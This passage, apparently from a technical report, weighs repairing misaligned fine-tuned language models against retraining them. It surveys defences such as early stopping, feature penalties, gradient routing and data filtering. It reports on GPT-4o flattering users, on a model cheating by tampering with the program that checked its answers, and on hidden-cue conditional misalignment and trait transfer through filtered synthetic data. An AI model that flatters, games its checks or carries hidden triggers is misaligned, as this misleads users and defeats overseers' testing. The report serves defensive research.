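Only the methods in the first two rows involve no training, and neither can separate the harmful part from the useful part. The next four don't train the faulty model, but they need another model or an adapter that has already been trained. This suits a company that has to repair hundreds of models built on one base, since it can reuse the same vector for all of them. A developer with a single faulty model gains much less, because estimating the harmful part requires collecting examples of the harm and fine-tuning a second model on them. That can take as much work as fine-tuning the base model again.

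## When must fine-tuning be started again from the base model?

For a developer with one faulty model, discarding it and fine-tuning the base model again can be less work than estimating the harmful part of its weights. If the new data is clean, a restart also leaves none of the harmful training behind. Developers may still prefer a repair, but rarely to save computing, since both options need little.

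### What a restart costs

A common rule for estimating the computing that training needs is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The table applies the rule to a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

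| | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-alignment on 140 examples of 500 tokens | 70,000 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 8 seconds |
| Fine-tuning again from the base model | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 | 20 minutes |
| Pretraining a new base model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 57 years |

The first row uses the number of examples OpenAI used to re-align its insecure-code model. A restart takes over a hundred times as much compute as that repair, but this is still only 20 minutes on one chip. With LoRA, it needs about a third less because training doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. Training a new base model takes 1.5 million times as much compute as the restart.

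The rule leaves out most of the work a restart involves. If the harmful data entered at an early stage of tuning, the developer has to repeat every later stage too, including any reinforcement learning, in which the model must write long answers before it can learn from them. The restarted model may also behave differently from the old one, since models trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ in their biases. A bank that spent months approving the old model would therefore have to test the new one from the beginning.

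Sometimes the developer doesn't have the fine-tuning data. A customer may have deleted it under a privacy agreement, or the developer may have downloaded a model that someone else fine-tuned. If the developer does have the data, somebody still has to find the harmful examples. Reading 6,000 examples at one a minute takes 100 hours, which is 300 times as long as the training.

### When a repair is not enough

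Four conditions favour a restart. One is that the harmful behaviour may depend on unknown cues. Re-alignment can leave conditional misalignment, where the model behaves harmfully only when a prompt resembles the harmful data, and a developer can't train or test against a cue without knowing what it is. Restarting from the base model with clean data removes the cue's effect even if nobody has identified it. This matters less if the developer still has the harmful examples and can build test prompts from them.

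The association may also be hard to separate from the skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach. If an insurer's model learned from the same examples to process claims and to rate claims under foreign names as less credible, restarting from the base model with fairly decided claims can teach the skill without the bias. Restarting can't help when the intended skill is itself harmful, as with a model trained to give reckless medical advice.

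A third reason to start again from the base model is that other people will receive the weights or train the model further. The developer can't supervise how they run or train it. They can run it without any edit to the hidden states, and their training may bring back associations that unlearning had only hidden.

Finally, a developer may need to guarantee that certain examples had no influence on a model's weights, for instance when a person demands that a company stop using their records. Restarting without those examples provides that guarantee. It can't guarantee that the model will never produce harmful outputs, because a language model normally gives every possible token some probability. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) found a similar limit in systems that reshape a base model's outputs and then filter them. In its experiments, using more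 compute for filtering reduced harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero.

A repair is often enough when the developer has the harmful data, runs the model on its own servers and can tolerate a small remaining rate of harmful answers. Askin and colleagues provide some further support for this. They made models misaligned by training them on bad answers from 12 combinations of subject and task, such as financial advice or summaries of medical texts, and then re-aligned each model on good answers from each combination. Most of the repairs brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of questions, even when the good answers came from a different task. They did not use those questions to search for hidden cues that could still trigger misalignment, so the result supports re-alignment only for ordinary use.

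A repair is also the better choice when the base model already has the association, since a restart would bring it back. And a repair can limit the damage while the developer prepares a more thorough fix.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI used a quick repair as a stopgap in April 2025. Its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a GPT-4o update, fully released on 25 April, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem within hours. On 28 April it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

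The fault came from several changes in the update rather than one bad dataset. These included fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

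A rollback is only the first half of a restart, because it discards the faulty model without training a replacement. OpenAI went back to an earlier tuned model, so it didn't lose all of its tuning, but users lost whatever was good in the update. OpenAI could roll back quickly only because it had kept the earlier version. Repeating the same training would have helped little, because the problem came from the combination of rewards.

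### Why a restart on the same data fails

If a developer fine-tunes the same base model again on the same examples in the same way, the new model will differ from the old one only by chance. A weak association may come back stronger or weaker, but a strong one will almost certainly return. The developer therefore has to change something before training again.

The obvious approach is to change the data. Removing the harmful examples works if the developer can find nearly all of them, but a small share of bad data can be enough to cause harm. Adjusting the proportions of examples may not work, as Steed and colleagues found with biographies of men and women. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to fine-tune a model on imperfect data without teaching it harmful associations.

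The simplest option is to stop fine-tuning sooner. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every five steps in a run of about 40 steps. They looked for the last checkpoint whose answers to 240 prompts were not significantly worse than those of a matching model trained on secure code.

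Seven training runs ended in misalignment. In five of these, the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint, and in the other two it had learned 75 and 87 per cent. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't offer checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3 per cent of its default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

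Early stopping failed for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after 39 per cent of their progress on the task, compared with 93 per cent for code. None could learn 90 per cent of the medical task and stay aligned. The test questions were partly about safety and harm, so a model that had learned to give dangerous advice would be likely to fail them. The harm is nearly the same thing as the skill being taught, so stopping training earlier cannot separate them.

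The result for code is encouraging but probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose each safe checkpoint with the same prompts they used to declare it safe, and a difference too small to be statistically significant may still be real. Prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour gave mixed results. The early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a model trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B's did about as badly as the fully trained model. Still, a developer who saved checkpoints can try an earlier one without retraining.

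### Blocking harmful features during training

A developer who is about to restart has something useful, which is the faulty model. Comparing it with the base model can show which internal features the new training should leave alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, turned this idea into a training penalty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on bad financial advice. Following much the same steps as OpenAI with GPT-4o, they picked out 20 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 that controlled misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

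L = L(task) + λ · Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model during training, zₖ⁰ is its activity in the base model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature's activity is 2 in the base model and rises to 5, the penalty is 9. If it falls to 1, there is no penalty. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the subtraction is reversed.

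Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent with little loss of coherence.

The same 20 features worked when the researchers fine-tuned on other subjects, such as bad legal advice and vulnerable code. Averaged over six subjects, misalignment fell by 93 per cent, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and task performance fell by 4.1 per cent of its former level. This transfer is surprising because Drake and Eberstadt found that the misalignment directions from different datasets barely overlapped. The results may differ because the 20 features cover several directions at once, or because the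 two studies used different models.

Misalignment gradually returned when training ran for more epochs (passes through the data), even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether changes in the later layers were bypassing the penalty, but misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen. Replacing the hidden states at layer 20 with the base model's while the model generated its answers eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other features at layer 20 that could control misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the rate lower. Longer training had apparently produced the same behaviour through features the original penalty didn't cover. A developer using this method should therefore train briefly and keep testing for misalignment.

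Concept ablation fine-tuning makes unwanted concepts unavailable during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, or principal component analysis of the differences between the fine-tuned and original models, to find directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts, such as crime, violence or secrecy. They removed these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn the task without them. After training, the model runs normally, without the directions being removed.

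When the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the better version of the ablation method made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times rarer in Mistral Small 24B. Both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also reduces misalignment, but the models trained with ablation were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples that were equally good at writing vulnerable code.

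Another of their tests is closer to a stereotype. The model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the right pronoun also matched the usual gender of a profession. The researchers then tested it on sentences where the match was reversed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model chose pronouns according to the profession. Removing features for gender and profession during training improved its accuracy on the reversed sentences. In some cases across this and other tasks with misleading patterns, accuracy rose from near 0 to near 100 per cent. This is unusually good evidence because no training example contradicted the stereotype, so filtering the data could not have helped.

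The method depends on people recognising the right directions. It failed on a task that required distinguishing two related grammatical concepts, because the researchers couldn't isolate features for them. They expect adding examples of good behaviour to work better against emergent misalignment where such examples are available.

### Comparing defences

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of defence that a company could add to a fine-tuning service in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice), then asked both general questions and questions on each dataset's subject. The following figures are their results averaged over the four datasets.

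| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, dataset's own subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's predictions (KL) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Penalty for changing the hidden states | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventative steering with an "evil" vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
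| 5% ordinary chat data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% chat data, chosen by score | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last row is the researchers' own method and, in their view, the best overall. It scores each candidate example by how much worse misaligned models predict it than an aligned model does:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model

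An example with losses of 3 and 2 scores 0.5. The researchers added the highest-scoring examples to the training data, leaving out refusals because these made the model's answers less coherent. The misaligned models used for scoring had not been trained on the dataset under test, so a company wouldn't need to know in advance what was wrong with a customer's data.

Some of the other defences interfered with learning. On the harder levels of an invented arithmetic task in which the usual symbols swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy, but with the KL penalty the model stayed at 0 or 1 per cent. The penalty did not impair learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, normal training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent, but with preventative steering at the strength used in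 the table, accuracy fell to 38 per cent. Adding ordinary chat data did not reduce accuracy.

Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the averages can't show whether particular cues still triggered harmful behavior. Such triggers are a concern for the last two rows because mixing good data with insecure code left GPT-4o misaligned when prompts resembled the code.

The last column matters more to a developer than to the researchers. Kaczér and colleagues count harmful answers in the dataset's own subject as successful learning, because they want defences that don't block what the customer is teaching. With their best method, the model still gives bad medical advice as often as before. An insurer whose claims data trains a model to treat foreign names as suspicious could use this method to keep the model from becoming malicious in general, but the model would still treat claimants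 with those names as suspicious.

### Confining the harm to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing is meant to confine unwanted learning to a part of the model that can be deleted. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a model two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. Training examples that a detector flagged as harmful updated only the second adapter, while other examples updated both. Some additional training used the first adapter alone, so that the model would learn to work without the second. The researchers then deleted the second adapter.

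The test used Qwen3-8B on number puzzles, where the model could cheat by tampering with the program that checked its answer. The detector recognised only one of three ways to cheat. During training the model cheated in that way on up to 38 per cent of attempts, but after the deletion it hardly cheated in any of the three ways. In a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. Using two adapters without routing the flagged examples left cheating at about 22 per cent.

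In a version for ordinary fine-tuning, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding work that included cheating. The resulting model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it, and solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered records. The method could be very useful to a developer who can find only some of the harmful examples. However, the researchers tested it on cheating, and a detector for subtle stereotypes might miss examples that have little in common with the ones it catches.

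### When filtered data still carries the trait

A developer who has removed harmful examples needs others to replace them, and the quickest source is another language model. This can bring the harm back even when every new example looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues took a "teacher" model that preferred owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. Numbers or code written by a misaligned teacher also made students misaligned, even after the researchers filtered the data to remove any sign of misalignment.

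The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues have a mathematical argument for why. A simplified version uses the task vector τ. Suppose the teacher's weights are the base model's plus a small τ, and the student starts as the base model. On a text x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about τ · ∇f(x). If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size η changes the student's weights by

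step = η · (τ · ∇f(x)) · ∇f(x)

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

τ · step = η · (τ · ∇f(x))²

A square is never negative, so a small step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. For example, suppose the teacher's change τ is (1, 2), and raising the second weight makes the model more malicious. Suppose also that the output on a number sequence depends equally on both weights, so that ∇f(x) is (1, 1). The teacher's output is then 3 higher than the student's. With a step size η of 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.3, 0.3), so the second weight rises even though the student has seen only numbers. A student from a different base model has different gradients, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

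Later experiments show that a shared origin matters a lot, but their results conflict on whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen models through numbers, and no preference rose by more than 1.3 percentage points. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Llama model on a million sequences written by a Qwen model, and the Llama model then named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, up from none. A Qwen student trained on the same data named it in 57 to 80 per cent.

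Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things that two models can share by using small models released in versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. For each pair of models, they counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student trained on neutral numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
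|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Changing the base model therefore greatly weakens the effect but does not rule it out. A few pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order still produced large rises, up to 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite other researchers who found that ordinary prose carries preferences from one model family to another, so the reassuring results for numbers may not hold for the text developers normally use.

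The traits can be more complicated than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. Conditional behaviour can evidently pass through data that contains neither the cue nor the response. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that social stereotypes can also pass through neutral-looking text that had been filtered to remove references to the stereotyped group.

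Having the student write the text doesn't solve the problem either. Askin and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher provides only the probability it assigns to each token. Misalignment transferred more strongly this way than when the student trained on the teacher's answers, so the developer has to check the teacher as well as the data.

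The safest replacement data for a restart comes from people, or from a model with a different base that the developer trusts. The developer should not use the faulty model to write or grade this data. If all the available data came from a faulty model with the same base, switching to a different base model may be easier than trying to clean the data.

### When the base model has the association

Restarting from an earlier model removes an association only if that model lacks it, which is true for some biases. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked each released version of OLMo 3 to write about people with given occupations. Except in heavily male occupations, the share of women in the models' writing was higher than in the American workforce. Each stage of tuning after pretraining further raised the odds that the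 person would be a woman. Someone building on the finished chat model could therefore avoid part of this skew by starting from the pretrained model instead, but would have to redo the developer's tuning.

If a model learned a harmful association in pretraining, the thorough remedy is to train a new base model on different text. For dangerous knowledge, there is good evidence that filtering the pretraining data has a lasting effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which undoing this filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing other safeguards.

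*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models trained on medical text filtered to include only safe material could still acquire the ability to answer harmful medical questions, by generalising from what they had learned. Filtering is also expensive for a developer who wants several models with different abilities removed, because each one needs its own pretraining run (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

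Isolating the unwanted material during pretraining avoids some of that work. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), as with the removable experts in Gemma 4, harmful text can update only a chosen set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to image generators in *Pristine Models*. They treated 131 categories of dogs and related animals in a standard image collection as safe and the other 869 categories as forbidden, then trained a separate branch of the model to hold the identities of the forbidden ones.

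| Model | Forbidden object appears when requested | Image quality score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 67% | 7.92 |
| Trained on safe images only | 2% | 10.72 |
| Trained on everything, forbidden branch detached | 0% | 8.35 |

The model with the detached branch kept most of what it could learn about lighting or composition from the forbidden images, which filtering would have lost. But the researchers had to specify the forbidden categories before training.

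A stereotype is much harder to name in this way. The association between nurses and women appears in millions of ordinary sentences, few of which anyone would call harmful, and deleting them all would also delete most of what the model could learn about nursing. Current practice targets more obvious material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal information from pretraining data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. A developer could rewrite sentences to balance the pronouns, but would have to decide how far the text should depart from the workforce's actual gender ratio, and would still have to pay for pretraining.

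It may be enough to repeat pretraining once, on a small model, and use that model to train others. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose makers had rewritten unsafe web pages before pretraining. Its safety survived later fine-tuning well, but it averaged only 27.4 per cent on general tests. They used it as the teacher in on-policy distillation for an ordinary model of the same size, which kept a general score of 48.2 per cent. Fine-tuning this student on maths then raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety tuning. The same teacher also improved larger Llama models. These tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so it remains untested whether a small model pretrained on balanced text could weaken a larger model's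 stereotypes in the same way.
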